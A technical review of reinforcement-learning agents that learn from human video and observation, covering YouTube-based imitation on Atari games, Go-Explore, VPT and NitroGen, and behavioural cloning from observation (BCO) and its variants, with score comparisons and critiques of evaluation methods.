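Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, collected several other human scores for the game. The demonstrations used for DQfD and Ape-X DQfD scored between 32,300 and 34,900 points, and the world record was 1,219,200. Scores in the YouTube videos that Aytar and colleagues used range from 6,100 to 242,900. The agent's 41,098 points are 8.7 times the average human score and a little above the DQfD demonstrations, but only 17% of the best video's score and about 3% of the record. The agent can fairly be described as better than an average player and about as good as a skilled one.

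The other games have lower maximum scores. Ecoffet and colleagues give the maximum in Pitfall! as 112,000 points, and the YouTube agent scored a little over half of that. In Private Eye, the agent's score was probably close to the maximum, since Aytar and colleagues report that it solved the whole first level.

The best test of imitation would be to compare the agent's score with that of the player it followed. The paper doesn't identify which of the scored videos supplied the checkpoints for Montezuma's Revenge, so we can't tell whether the agent matched that player or fell far short. It was probably not the 6,100-point video, because an agent that isn't rewarded for points has little incentive to do anything the player didn't do, and it would be unlikely to reach 35,926 by following someone who stopped at 6,100.

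Two reviewers of the paper by Aytar and colleagues asked how the videos had been selected and how good the players were. One suspected that expert play might explain the agent's advantage over DQfD. Aytar and colleagues confirmed that the videos showed experts, and the reviewers asked them to add the scores to the paper. In Montezuma's Revenge, at least, the quality of the demonstrations can't fully explain the advantage, because DQfD also learned from good players and reached only about a seventh of their scores.

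A third reviewer wanted evidence that the method worked with other videos, because it might suit some recordings better than others. The final paper by Aytar and colleagues includes a trial with three different expert videos, but three is too few to measure how much the results depend on the choice of demonstrator.

### How the testers ran the games

The scores look more reliable than they are, partly because the table reports the best policy for each game. Aytar and colleagues averaged that policy's score over 200 episodes, which measures it accurately but doesn't show how often training produces a policy that good.

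This is a concern in Montezuma's Revenge because, as Burda and colleagues observe, results there depend heavily on discrete choices, such as going left or right out of the first room, so a few training runs end up far from the rest. In one of their experiments, the average was 10,070 points and a single run averaged 14,415. For comparison, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, picked the best saved version of each agent, played another 1,000 episodes with it to remove the effect of lucky selection, and then averaged over five training runs.

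To add randomness, Aytar and colleagues began each test episode with between 1 and 30 do-nothing actions. They did not use sticky actions, which are a stronger safeguard against memorised inputs. Burda and colleagues state that none of the demonstration-based work on Montezuma's Revenge up to that time used sticky actions, and add that such methods benefit from the game's determinism.

Salimans and Chen tested one agent under different kinds of randomness. Up to 30 do-nothing actions at the start of an episode did not significantly hurt its performance, and most episodes still matched the 71,500 points of its demonstration. With sticky actions, its average score fell to about 10,000. A 1% chance of a random action at each step had a similar effect, reducing its score to 8,400. They say that such disturbances also hurt human players, though less.

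These numbers don't show what the YouTube agent would score with sticky actions, because the two agents learned in different ways. But passing the do-nothing test is clearly weak evidence of how well an agent copes with sticky actions. The list of best previous scores in *First return, then explore* omits every result obtained only with do-nothing starts.

### One demonstration and an emulator that can go back

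Salimans and Chen's agent came out within weeks of the first version of the YouTube paper and scored nearly twice as much in Montezuma's Revenge. It also used a single demonstration, though of a very different kind.

The two researchers made the recording themselves, as novices, with a tool that let them rewind the game and undo mistakes. It lasts about 15 minutes and reaches a score of 71,500 points. It includes the complete emulator state at each step, so a program can start the game from any moment in the recording.

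The agent first starts just before the last part of the demonstration and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game score, to do at least as well as the demonstrator from there. Once 20% of the attempts succeed, the starting point moves back a little. To learn to get the first key, for example, the agent starts right in front of it, where one jump is enough, then halfway up the ladder, then on the far side of the skull, then on the rope. At each stage, it has already learned most of what follows. Training ends when the agent can start from the beginning of the game.

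Salimans and Chen use a toy problem to show how much this reduces exploration. An agent walks along a cliff of N steps, and at each step one action moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge. The only reward is at the far end. Random play needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to find the reward, or about a million for N = 20. If the starting point is instead moved back gradually from the end, the total is on the order of N², or 400 for N = 20.

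The trained agent scored 74,500 points. It picked up more diamonds than the demonstrators did, and at one point it used a key that reappears after a long enough wait, which neither of them knew about. The method does not reward resemblance to the demonstration, so the agent could depart from it. The YouTube agent with only the imitation reward would have earned nothing for taking the extra diamonds.

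This result took two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames, so Salimans and Chen could not repeat it often enough to measure how consistently the method worked. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), mentions that some runs failed to converge. Ecoffet and colleagues later used the same procedure with demonstrations that solved the first level. It succeeded in only 40% of attempts with a single demonstration, but in all five attempts with ten demonstrations at a time.

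It also failed in Pitfall!, where Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for the whole demonstration. They suspect the game is harder to see, since they had trouble playing it themselves on the reduced screen the agent gets. The YouTube agent averaged 60,259 points in Pitfall!.

A YouTube video can't replace such a demonstration, because it has no emulator states to restart from and no logged score for deciding when to move the starting point back. Salimans and Chen acknowledge that the imitation methods need less control over the game, because they always start it from the beginning.

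### Agents that later explored without a demonstration

Five months after the YouTube result, Burda and colleagues published the first strong result on these games without a demonstrator. Their method, random network distillation, rewards the agent for seeing something new. One network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network predicts badly on screens unlike those it was trained on, so the agent's bonus is the size of the prediction error.

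With sticky actions, this agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, −3 in Pitfall! and 8,666 in Private Eye. In Montezuma's Revenge, it often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms but seldom finished the level. Burda and colleagues attribute this to how the agent uses its keys. The level has six locked doors but only four keys, each of which works once, and the last room is behind two of those doors. A player who spends the keys on the first doors they reach gets points immediately but can't finish the level. The novelty bonus is too weak to make the agent save its keys.

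A video supplies this with almost no extra work. If the player walks past a door while still holding the key, the next checkpoints lie farther along the player's route, so an agent gains no imitation reward for stopping to open the door. Aytar and colleagues claim to be the first to solve the entire first level.

The next advance, Go-Explore, did use emulator resets. Ecoffet and colleagues introduced it in 2019. It keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached, restores the emulator to one of them, presses buttons at random for 100 steps and adds any new situations to the archive. To identify new situations, it shrinks the screen to a small grey image, 11 by 8 pixels in the first version, and groups together all screens that look the same at that size.

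This search yields a sequence of button presses that works only in a deterministic emulator. A second phase uses the backward procedure of Salimans and Chen to turn several such sequences into a policy that can handle sticky actions. Go-Explore therefore still learns from demonstrations with actions and emulator states, but it generates them itself.

The 2019 version of the search found no reward in Pitfall! using the shrunken screen, probably because many places in that game look alike but require different actions. Ecoffet and colleagues improved on this in 2020 by automatically adjusting the size of the picture during the search. They also tested a version with knowledge of the game, in which small hand-written programs read the explorer's position and room from the screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, the programs also read the level and keys.

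| Agent | Human demonstration | Restores emulator states | Test | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aytar and colleagues, both rewards | YouTube video | No | Do-nothing starts | 41,098 | 60,259 | 98,763 |
| Salimans and Chen | One, with emulator states | Yes | Slight randomness in the policy | 74,500 | Failed | – |
| The same agent | One, with emulator states | Yes | Sticky actions | 10,000 | Failed | – |
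| Random network distillation | None | No | Sticky actions | 8,152 | −3 | 8,666 |
| Go-Explore (2020), shrunken screen | None | Yes | Sticky actions | 43,791 | 6,954 | 95,756 |
| Go-Explore (2020), game knowledge | None | Yes | Sticky actions | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | – |

Within two years, Go-Explore, with no human demonstration and no knowledge of the game, had reached the YouTube agent's level in Montezuma's Revenge and nearly its level in Private Eye, on a harder test. But in Pitfall! it scored 6,954 points against the YouTube agent's 60,259, and only the version of Go-Explore with game knowledge beat the YouTube agent. That version also passed the human world record in Montezuma's Revenge.

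Agent57, another agent from 2020, also beat the average human score in every game of the Atari benchmark, using a completely different method. Ecoffet and colleagues object that its developers tested it under mostly deterministic conditions. The same objection applies to the YouTube agent, so the two are at least comparable in that respect.

Restoring emulator states is a considerable advantage, and Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version of Go-Explore that does without it. This version has to play its way back to a promising situation, and it learns how by following the chain of situations that first led there. The YouTube agent uses its checkpoints similarly, but Go-Explore's chain comes from its own past play rather than from a video. With game knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge, more than twice the YouTube agent's score. In Pitfall! it averaged 20,093,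 a third of the YouTube agent's score on its easier test.

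## How much can a video differ from the emulator before imitation fails?

The YouTube agent learned from recordings that looked different from its own screen, although Aytar and colleagues had removed some of the differences before training. How much a difference harms imitation depends on what kind it is and on how the agent uses the video. An embedding reward has different weaknesses from an inverse dynamics model trained on emulator frames.

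### Differences in appearance, timing, content and viewpoint

Recordings vary in colour, resolution and cropping, and many have a logo, webcam picture or chat window over the game. A difference that stays constant throughout a video may shift all of its embeddings in roughly the same direction. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the agent's screen has the centred embedding (0, 1), and the recording's colours add (2, 0) to every frame's embedding. The video frame from the same moment then has the embedding (2, 1), and the normalised dot product of the two is 1/√5, or about 0.45. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the agent gets no reward even though the frames match perfectly. Subtracting a separate average for each source would remove the shift, but Aytar and colleagues do not say whether they did this.

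An inverse dynamics model compares neighbouring frames, so a logo that never moves may do little harm. A webcam picture or a scrolling chat causes more trouble because it changes without any button press, and the model still assigns an action to every step. If those labels are wrong, behavioural cloning trains on them as if they were right. This is worse than an embedding failing to match a screen, which only results in a missed reward.

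Differences in pace matter little to the embedding reward, because no checkpoint has a deadline. But a title card or advertisement that covers two neighbouring checkpoints, which takes about two seconds, can stop the agent from earning rewards for the rest of the video. A cut is less serious. If an editor removes 30 seconds of play, the agent has to play through the missing stretch, about 28 checkpoints, without a reward, and can then start earning rewards again.

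For an inverse dynamics model, a cut in the video produces one meaningless label. A different frame rate is worse because it affects every label. If the explorer moves two pixels between frames in the emulator and four in the video, the model has to label steps unlike any it was trained on. The embedding can also get worse, since its input is a stack of four frames, which now covers twice as much time.

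A video may also differ in content, showing a version of the game for another machine, a later level, or a more or less skilled player. The agent can't match checkpoints from rooms that its own version doesn't have. An inverse dynamics model may still work in an unfamiliar room if the explorer moves as usual there, but it will be less reliable for actions that never occurred in its training data, such as climbing a rope that random play never reached. A poor player needn't reduce the accuracy of either method, but the player's skill does change what the agent learns, because following a poor player earns the same imitation reward as following a good one.

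A moving viewpoint would probably hurt the embedding reward most. In a first-person game, the picture depends on where the player is and which way they are facing, so the agent would have to match both to collect a checkpoint. An inverse dynamics model may even benefit from a moving viewpoint, because when the whole picture slides left, the player has probably turned right.

### What the researchers removed before training

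Aytar and colleagues list a clip window for each video, the rectangle that contains the game. For Montezuma's Revenge, the windows are between 1.4 and 2.0 times as wide as they are high, while the emulator's frame is only 0.76 times as wide as it is high. The researchers cropped each video to its window and resized the result to 140 by 140 pixels, which largely removed the differences in shape and position. One window for Private Eye starts 59 pixels to the left of the video's edge, presumably because the recording had cut off part of the game screen.

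The paper describes its only preprocessing as an affine transformation, which can shift, stretch, rotate and skew a picture. A program calculated the transformation by matching distinctive corners in the first frame of each video, then applied it to the whole recording. Clipping and resizing amount to a shift and a stretch, so the clip windows probably come from this step, though the paper does not say whether anyone set or corrected them by hand. One calculation per video is enough for Atari footage as long as the game stays in the same part of the picture. It would fail if the player resized the window during the recording.

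The start times removed another difference. One of the Pitfall! videos begins 25.6 seconds in, which is equivalent to 24 checkpoints. If those seconds showed a menu or an introduction, leaving them in would have placed 24 unreachable checkpoints at the start of the trail, and the agent would have earned imitation reward only through false matches. The researchers probably also converted the recordings to a common frame rate.

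The embedding therefore had to handle differences in colour, sharpness and overlays, as well as small alignment errors. During training, the program cropped each 140-pixel picture to 128 pixels at a random position, which made the embedding less sensitive to those errors. The paper does not show how the agent would have performed without the alignment.

### What three demonstrations can show

Aytar and colleagues trained three agents, each on a different video of Montezuma's Revenge, and all three cleared the first level. The best agent learned from the "expert 1" video, which looked least like the emulator. The researchers conclude that domain shift in the demonstrations is "not a significant factor on performance".

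Three videos are too few to support that claim. If appearance had no effect, the video with the largest shift would still have ranked first one time in three. The players also differed in skill and route, and a better route could have made up for a worse visual match. The researchers give no numerical measure of the shift, and they don't identify expert 1 in their list of videos.

Apart from a video they used only to test alignment, the researchers had just one recording of the game that the embedding network hadn't trained on. At least two of the three demonstrations must therefore have come from the training videos, whose appearance the network had already learned to handle. The trial shows that three recordings with visibly different pictures could each guide an agent through the first level. It can't show how performance changes as the difference grows, because none of the agents failed.

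Aytar and colleagues say they used the extra video, which they describe as far outside the distribution of the others, to test how robust the embedding is. It might have shown where matching fails, but they give no separate score for it and never used it to guide an agent. The cycle-consistency scores come from the ordinary test and training videos.

### An adversarial method that made no progress

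Besides checkpoints, Aytar and colleagues tried another way to overcome the domain gap. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) trains a discriminator to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a non-expert's, and rewards the agent when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. A second classifier predicts which environment a picture came from, and training adjusts the shared visual layers to make this classifier fail, so that the discriminator can't identify the agent by colour or camera angle.

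Stadie and colleagues added the second classifier because an ordinary discriminator would quickly learn the differences between the two environments and ignore behaviour. They tested the method on three simple simulated tasks: moving a point to a target, reaching with an arm and balancing a pole. The camera angle differed by about 40 degrees in the first two tasks, and the pole's colour differed in the third.

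Aytar and colleagues report only that they were "unable to make progress using the very long YouTube demonstration trajectories". They give no learning curves or settings, so we can only guess at the cause. One possibility is the lack of bad demonstrations. Stadie and colleagues collect both expert and non-expert play in the expert's environment, which lets the discriminator learn what skill looks like there. If all the expert frames come from YouTube and all the non-expert frames come from the emulator, the expert label always matches the source. The two parts of the training then conflict, because removing the information that identifies the source also removes the information that separates expert from non-expert play.

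Long videos could also cause trouble because the discriminator classifies pairs of frames a few steps apart without taking into account whether the agent reached them in order. Most frames of a ten-minute video of Montezuma's Revenge show rooms that a beginner never sees, so the discriminator can distinguish the expert from the agent by the room alone. An agent stuck in the first room would then get a low reward whether it walked towards the key or away from it. Checkpoints avoid this by comparing the agent only with what comes next in the video.

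*Domain-Adversarial and Conditional State Space Model for Imitation Learning* (2020) also attributes the difficulties of third-person imitation to the sample inefficiency of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error without a model of the environment. This can't be the whole explanation here, because the successful YouTube agent also used model-free reinforcement learning.

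### Reviewers' questions and attempts to repeat the work

The conference reviewers asked how Aytar and colleagues had selected their videos. The selection also matters for the domain gap, because recordings that resembled each other would have been easier to match. One reviewer later wrote that the reply had answered the question. According to the published supplement, the researchers looked for videos that differed in appearance. Another reviewer wanted to see the frames after preprocessing, and the supplement now shows the first frame of every video.

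The question about viewpoint remained open. A reviewer noted that Atari games have a fixed viewpoint and that the researchers had also aligned the recordings. The reviewer asked how crucial the alignment was and whether the method would work in first-person games. The reviewer's comment after the researchers' reply mentions only the quality of the demonstrations, and the paper contains no experiment on either point.

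Independent reimplementations could have tested other videos, but the software index entries for two of them list no scores, so they don't show whether anyone did this or reproduced the original result. The Ecosyste.ms entry *HardRLWithYoutube* records a copy of a TensorFlow version by the GitHub user MaxSobolMark. Another programmer started a PyTorch version of Aytar and colleagues' method on 28 January 2019, labelled it a work in progress and last changed it three days later.

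### Filtering footage of Minecraft

Researchers still use Atari games to test methods of learning from video. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Mirror, an agent that follows a video model's plans, on Atari games. But much of the evidence about internet footage comes from newer games, for which researchers can collect thousands of hours and discard footage that doesn't fit.

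*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) did this for Minecraft, a first-person game in which players gather materials and build. Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" produced about 270,000 hours of video. A segment counted as clean if it had no overlays and showed survival mode, in which players start with nothing. Paid workers labelled 8,800 images as clean or unclean, and a classifier trained on these images reduced the collection to about 70,000 hours. The filter removed differences in both appearance and content, but it also discarded about three quarters of the footage, which would leave too little for a researcher with only four Atari videos.

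To label the actions, Baker and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of contractor play with recorded key presses and mouse movements. On unseen contractor play, the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement. Mouse movement turns the player's view in Minecraft, so the second figure fits the idea that a moving viewpoint can help an inverse dynamics model. But the test frames came from the same kind of recording as the training frames, so these figures don't measure how accurate the labels are on YouTube footage, where compression and video settings may differ.

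Behavioural cloning on the labelled footage produced an agent that chopped trees, made planks and sometimes built a crafting table. It built 0.19 crafting tables an hour on average, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further training with reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools.

As training continued, the model's prediction errors on internet footage kept falling, but after seven passes through the data its errors on the contractors' recordings began to rise. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors played differently from the people in the internet footage or that their recordings looked different. The agent's play did not get noticeably worse over the same period, so whatever caused the rise did not make imitation fail.

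*Pixels to Play* (2025) describes a similar approach for several 3D games, but it uses a commercial vision-language model, a general-purpose model that can answer questions about pictures, instead of a purpose-built filter. The model first checks whether a video is relevant, then cuts out scenes that aren't gameplay. This would remove the menus and introductions that can block a trail of checkpoints. The evaluation was qualitative, so it doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

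### Reading the buttons from the screen

Some players show a picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. This picture is another distraction for an embedding, but Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, used it to recover the actions without an inverse dynamics model. They collected 71,000 hours of these videos. For each video, a program located the controller by comparing 25 frames with about 300 controller pictures, and a neural network then identified the pressed buttons and joystick positions.

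The researchers trained this network on eight million artificial examples with varying controller size, transparency and video compression, so it could handle differences between recordings. To test it, they recorded six games with randomly varied displays and logged the real inputs. The network identified 96% of button states correctly, and its predictions explained 84% of the variance in joystick position. This test is closer to real footage than the one for VPT, because the researchers imitated the variation found online.

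Magne and colleagues kept about 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. They used only segments with an input in at least half the time steps, because a model trained on all the footage too often gave no input. They masked the controller display so that the policy couldn't read the actions from it, but left some other overlays in place. They list livestream chats, subscription prompts, delays in the display and players who assign buttons differently among the remaining sources of noise. During training they randomly changed the colours, cropped the frames and rotated them by up to five degrees.

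A single policy trained on this material completed some tasks in each of a range of 2D and 3D games, without further training for any of them. The researchers then left one game out of the training data and fine-tuned the model on limited footage from it. On average, the model completed 10% more tasks, in relative terms, than one trained from scratch on the same footage, and up to 52% more for one type of task with 30 hours of data. Overlays and colour differences evidently don't prevent imitation when the training data is this large and varied, but an Atari agent whose embedding was trained on three recordings has much less data and variety to learn from.

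### Choosing videos that match the agent's situation

*ASH* (Schneider, Sun and colleagues, 2026) focuses on differences in content. Its agent plays *Pokémon Emerald* and *The Legend of Zelda: The Minish Cap*, which take dozens of hours to finish, so most videos of either game don't show the part where the agent is stuck. The researchers collected about 22,000 YouTube videos of *Pokémon Emerald* and 17,000 of *The Minish Cap*. When one of four agents goes 20 minutes without reaching a new key moment, a program searches the collection for videos that resemble what the agents have recently seen.

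The search uses a pretrained visual network to embed one frame every two seconds. It compares stretches of 540 frames, or 18 minutes, and pairs each video frame with the most similar unpaired agent frame. Using each agent frame only once prevents a single coincidence from deciding the match. When the researchers ranked videos by their single best pair of frames, the search sometimes matched one black screen with another. In a blind comparison, human judges found 94% of the videos from the full method relevant, compared with 69% for the single best pair and 8% for a random choice.

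This selection strongly affected what the agent could learn. Schneider and colleagues report that a policy trained directly on the whole collection did not get past the first few milestones, even with labels from their best inverse dynamics model. For their comparison with VPT, they had to pick 400 hours of good footage by hand.

The inverse dynamics model also needed training on play from beyond the start of the game. Its first version, trained on random play that covered only the start, identified 60% of movement directions correctly on a test set from Pokémon. After repeated training on the agents' own play, it reached 81%. When the researchers used the first version to label the 400 selected hours, the policies trained on that footage never completed the third milestone or any later one, even though the footage itself was good. The accuracy figures again come from emulator frames, so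 the error rate on the YouTube videos is unknown.

After eight hours of play, ASH averaged 11.2 of 12 milestones in Pokémon and 9.9 of 12 in Zelda. The paper's figures for the competing methods conflict. In the abstract, the strongest of them averages 9.3 and 7.8, but according to the results section, none got past milestone 8 in Pokémon or 6 in Zelda. ASH is ahead by either set of figures, though its averages come from only three training runs per game, each with four agents that shared a policy.

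The comparison policies, which were fixed, also failed at a change within the game. They began pressing buttons at random when they entered the castle in Zelda, where the surroundings suddenly look different, and never found the way out. ASH's policy also faltered there and recovered only after retraining on newly retrieved videos.

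## How does behavioural cloning from observation recover the missing actions?

VPT and ASH both labelled their footage with an inverse dynamics model, and ASH's policies got stuck early when that model was weak. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) introduced BCO, a much smaller method that works the same way. The agent first trains an inverse dynamics model on its own random play.

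An inverse dynamics model estimates P(a | s, s′), the probability that an agent took action a, given that the state changed from s to s′. Burnwal and colleagues contrast it with a forward dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. A forward model can't label a video directly because it needs the missing action as an input, whereas an inverse model needs only the two states. The agent can learn an inverse model without a demonstrator, using its own recorded actions and the states before and after each one.

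### From random play to a policy

MountainCar, one of the tasks Torabi and colleagues used, is simple enough to follow by hand. A car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The car's engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so it has to drive up the opposite hill first to gain speed. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the agent can push left, push right or do nothing.

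Before it receives any demonstration, the agent acts at random for 2,000 steps and stores each step as a triple of state, action and next state. A neural network then learns to predict the action from the two states. Training uses maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights θ that make the actions actually taken as probable as possible:

θ\* = arg max over θ of Πᵢ p_θ(aᵢ | xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁)

Here x is the part of the state that describes the agent itself, which in MountainCar is the whole state.

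Suppose at one spot the slope reduces the car's velocity by 2 per step, while the engine adds or subtracts 1. Pushing left then changes the velocity by −3, doing nothing by −2 and pushing right by −1. After enough random play near that spot, the model can identify a change of −1 as a push to the right. Higher up the hill, where the agent has rarely been, the model has to extrapolate. If it estimates that the slope there subtracts only 1, it will misclassify the same push to the right as doing nothing.

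When a demonstration arrives, the model takes each pair of consecutive states and gives every action a probability. BCO labels the step with the most likely action, ãᵢ, and discards the probabilities. A step with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 therefore gets a label that counts as much as one with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The policy π, with weights φ, then trains on the demonstrator's states and the inferred actions:

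φ\* = arg max over φ of Πᵢ π_φ(ãᵢ | sᵢ)

This is the usual behavioural cloning objective with inferred actions in place of recorded ones, written as a product instead of an average of logarithms.

For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the inverse model outputs the mean of a normal distribution for each dimension of the action, and BCO uses these means as the label.

In their 2019 survey, Torabi and colleagues contrast BCO with an earlier robot system by Nair and others, which inferred the actions in a single video and carried them out directly. That system can reproduce one recording, but BCO's policy can combine several demonstrations and respond to states that differ from those demonstrated.

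### Improving the labels with the agent's own play

BCO(0) stops once it has trained the policy, so it needs no interaction with the environment after the demonstration arrives. In BCO(α), the agent then plays briefly with its new policy and uses the resulting triples to update the inverse dynamics model. The improved model relabels the demonstration, and the policy trains on the new labels. This cycle repeats until the policy stops improving.

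Iterating helps for the same reason as in ASH, where random play covered only the start of the game. In MountainCar, random play mostly keeps the car near the valley floor, while a policy that imitates the demonstrator even roughly will climb higher and collect triples there. *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2020) describes the same problem with a robot hand, which has too many actions to explore at random. It also alternates between training the model and training the policy.

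The number α sets how long the agent plays in each cycle. If the agent took |I| random steps before the demonstration, it takes M = α|I| steps per cycle afterwards. With |I| = 2,000 and α = 0.002, M is four steps. Torabi and colleagues report that with one MountainCar demonstration, the agent needed 6,825 further steps on average, or about 1,700 cycles, for a total of 8,825 steps including the 2,000 random ones.

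A larger α gives the inverse model more new data and generally led to better policies, but it required more interaction. After the same single demonstration, the agent took 23,475 steps at α = 0.004 and 28,950 at α = 0.01. On a robot, each step takes time and may cause damage, so it helps that BCO(0) lets the agent practise beforehand in a safe place and reuse the model for many tasks. An Atari emulator takes little compute to run, so a researcher would usually accept more steps to get better labels.

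### Tests on four simulated control tasks

Torabi and colleagues tested BCO on four tasks, with different amounts of random play before the demonstration:

| Task | What the agent must do | Random steps |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 1,000 |
| MountainCar | Drive a car out of a valley | 2,000 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of an arm to a target | 5,000 |
| Ant | Make a four-legged body run as fast as possible | 500,000 |

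The demonstrations came from agents that Torabi and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning on each task's reward. They ran every experiment 20 times and measured the trained policies over 5,000 episodes. They compared BCO with three methods that had the demonstrator's true actions: behavioural cloning, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and feature expectation matching (FEM). GAIL and FEM learn a cost function from the demonstration and then practise by trial and error.

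On CartPole, every method matched the demonstrator. BCO(0) did almost as well as GAIL on Ant, and much better than GAIL on Reacher when there were few demonstrations. GAIL and FEM needed at least 40 times as many interactions to reach BCO(0)'s performance. The comparison is less favourable to BCO(α), which involves further play. On Reacher with ten demonstrations and α = 0.01, it took about 1.06 million steps in total, more than 200 times as many as BCO(0), although Torabi and colleagues say this was still far fewer than GAIL and FEM used.

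On MountainCar, BCO(0) did worse than the other methods. One likely reason is the lack of random play on the upper slopes. Another may be that each demonstration contained only five steps, compared with 50 in Reacher and Ant. With a single demonstration, one wrong label would spoil a fifth of the training data. Behavioural cloning used equally short demonstrations but had the correct actions.

Torabi and colleagues did not test behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) on any Atari game. Their agents received a short list of exact measurements: two numbers in MountainCar, four in CartPole and 111 in Ant. An Atari frame has 33,600 pixels, and a model has to find the player among them before it can tell how the player moved. When other researchers later tried BCO on Atari, it often inferred the wrong actions.

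### Separating the agent from the task

BCO assumes that every state divides into an agent part and a task part. In Reacher, the agent part describes the arm's position and movement, and the task part describes the target's position, which changes each episode. The inverse dynamics model receives only the agent part, so it can learn how the arm responds to forces before anyone has chosen a target, and the same model works for every target. The policy receives both parts because the right action depends on where the target is.

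The simulator makes this division easy by supplying the arm and the target as separate numbers. A screen from Montezuma's Revenge shows the explorer, the skull, the ladders and the key in one picture, so someone would have to write a program to find the explorer or train a network to do it.

*Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses an inverse dynamics model to find the part of the Atari screen that the agent controls. The model divides the screen into a grid and gives each cell a weight when it predicts the agent's action. The prediction improves when the weight falls on cells that change with the agent's choices, so the model tends to give those cells more weight. But this works only when the action has a visible effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, pressing a button in the middle of a jump does nothing, so no cell contains evidence of what the agent pressed.

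To infer actions in Montezuma's Revenge, the model would need to know the explorer's surroundings even if it had a perfect outline of him, because pressing up moves him on a ladder but not on an open floor. In MountainCar, the car's position determines the slope because the hills never change, but in Montezuma's Revenge, the same position can be on a ladder in one room and in mid-air in another. In Reacher, the arm's state can be cleanly separated from the target's only because the target doesn't affect how the arm moves.

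### Learning only from successful runs

Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Augmented Behavioral Cloning from Observation* that iterating can make BCO worse. An early policy plays badly and produces triples unlike anything in the demonstration. An inverse model retrained on these triples labels the demonstration less accurately, so the next policy plays even worse. They describe BCO(α) as retraining the model only on the latest policy's play, but Torabi and colleagues' pseudocode seems to add the new triples to the old ones, which would weaken the effect.

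Monteiro and colleagues observed the decline in five-by-five mazes. The agent starts at the top left and must reach the bottom right, so the demonstrators mostly move south and east. After two cycles, BCO's inverse model had stopped predicting north and west, so the policy never learned those moves and could not get through a maze that required a detour.

The ABCO method controls which triples the inverse model learns from. After each cycle, the agent attempts a set of episodes, and a program checks which ones reached the goal. ABCO discards the failed runs, samples from the successful ones, and fills the rest of the training set with random play, whose share shrinks as the policy improves. If the agent solves 30 of 100 mazes, about 30% of the data comes from its successful runs and 70% from random play.

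ABCO also adds self-attention, a network component that relates distant parts of a picture to each other. In the five-by-five mazes, Monteiro and colleagues measured what each change contributed, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| BCO | −0.112 |
| Self-attention only | −0.415 |
| Random play plus all of the agent's runs | 0.628 |
| Random play plus successful runs only | 0.717 |
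| Self-attention, random play and all runs | 0.759 |
| Self-attention, random play and successful runs (ABCO) | 0.960 |

Most of the gain comes from keeping random play in the training set. Random play contains all four moves in similar numbers, so the model continues to train on examples of north and west. Excluding failed runs adds only 0.089 without self-attention and 0.201 with it.

ABCO doesn't use the reward, but it needs to know whether a run succeeded. That is easy to check when the goal is to solve a maze or get a car to a flag. In Montezuma's Revenge, someone would have to decide whether success meant getting the key, leaving the room or finishing the level. A distant goal would also make the selection useless at first. If no run succeeded, the whole training set would be random play, and the inverse model would learn from the same kind of data as in BCO(0).

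### Drawing actions at random

*Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration*, by Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2020), introduces IUPE, a later method from the same group. IUPE again combines successful runs with random play, but no longer always takes the most likely action. If the inverse model gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, IUPE draws the label with those probabilities. The policy chooses its moves in the same way. As the networks give more probability to the most likely action, other actions are drawn less often, so the randomness falls without a preset schedule.

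Both 2020 papers used CartPole and the tasks below. All the methods reached the maximum score on CartPole. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part arm up to a given height. The figures are average rewards, so higher is better. An agent that takes a short path through a maze scores close to 1.

| | Random play | Demonstrator | Cloning with true actions | BCO | ABCO | IUPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
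| MountainCar | −200.0 | −147.3 | −117.7 | −150.0 | −132.3 | −130.7 |
| Acrobot | −482.6 | −110.1 | −83.6 | −117.6 | −77.9 | −78.1 |
| Maze, 3 × 3 | 0.557 | 0.963 | 0.180 | 0.927 | 0.908 | 0.927 |
| Maze, 5 × 5 | 0.166 | 0.970 | −0.507 | 0.104 | 0.932 | 0.971 |
| Maze, 10 × 10 | −0.415 | 0.981 | −1.000 | −0.941 | 0.784 | 0.981 |

ABCO and IUPE clearly improve on BCO except in the smallest maze. IUPE does substantially better than ABCO in the largest maze, but only very slightly better in MountainCar and no better in Acrobot.

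Behavioural cloning with the true actions did worse than random play in all three mazes, so correct labels alone were not enough. Gavenski and colleagues describe agents that step back and forth forever. A policy that always picks its most likely action can't escape such a loop, but it eventually will if it samples actions from its predicted probabilities instead. In the largest maze, sampling was the most effective single change, raising BCO's score from −0.416 to 0.734 on the scale where the demonstrator scores 1. Some of IUPE's success therefore probably comes from getting stuck less often rather than from recovering the demonstrator's actions more accurately.

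The two papers report different results for the changes in the largest maze. ABCO scored 0.860 on that scale in its own paper, but the combination of self-attention and sampling scored only 0.367 in the IUPE paper. The sampling rules differ slightly, which may explain some of the gap.
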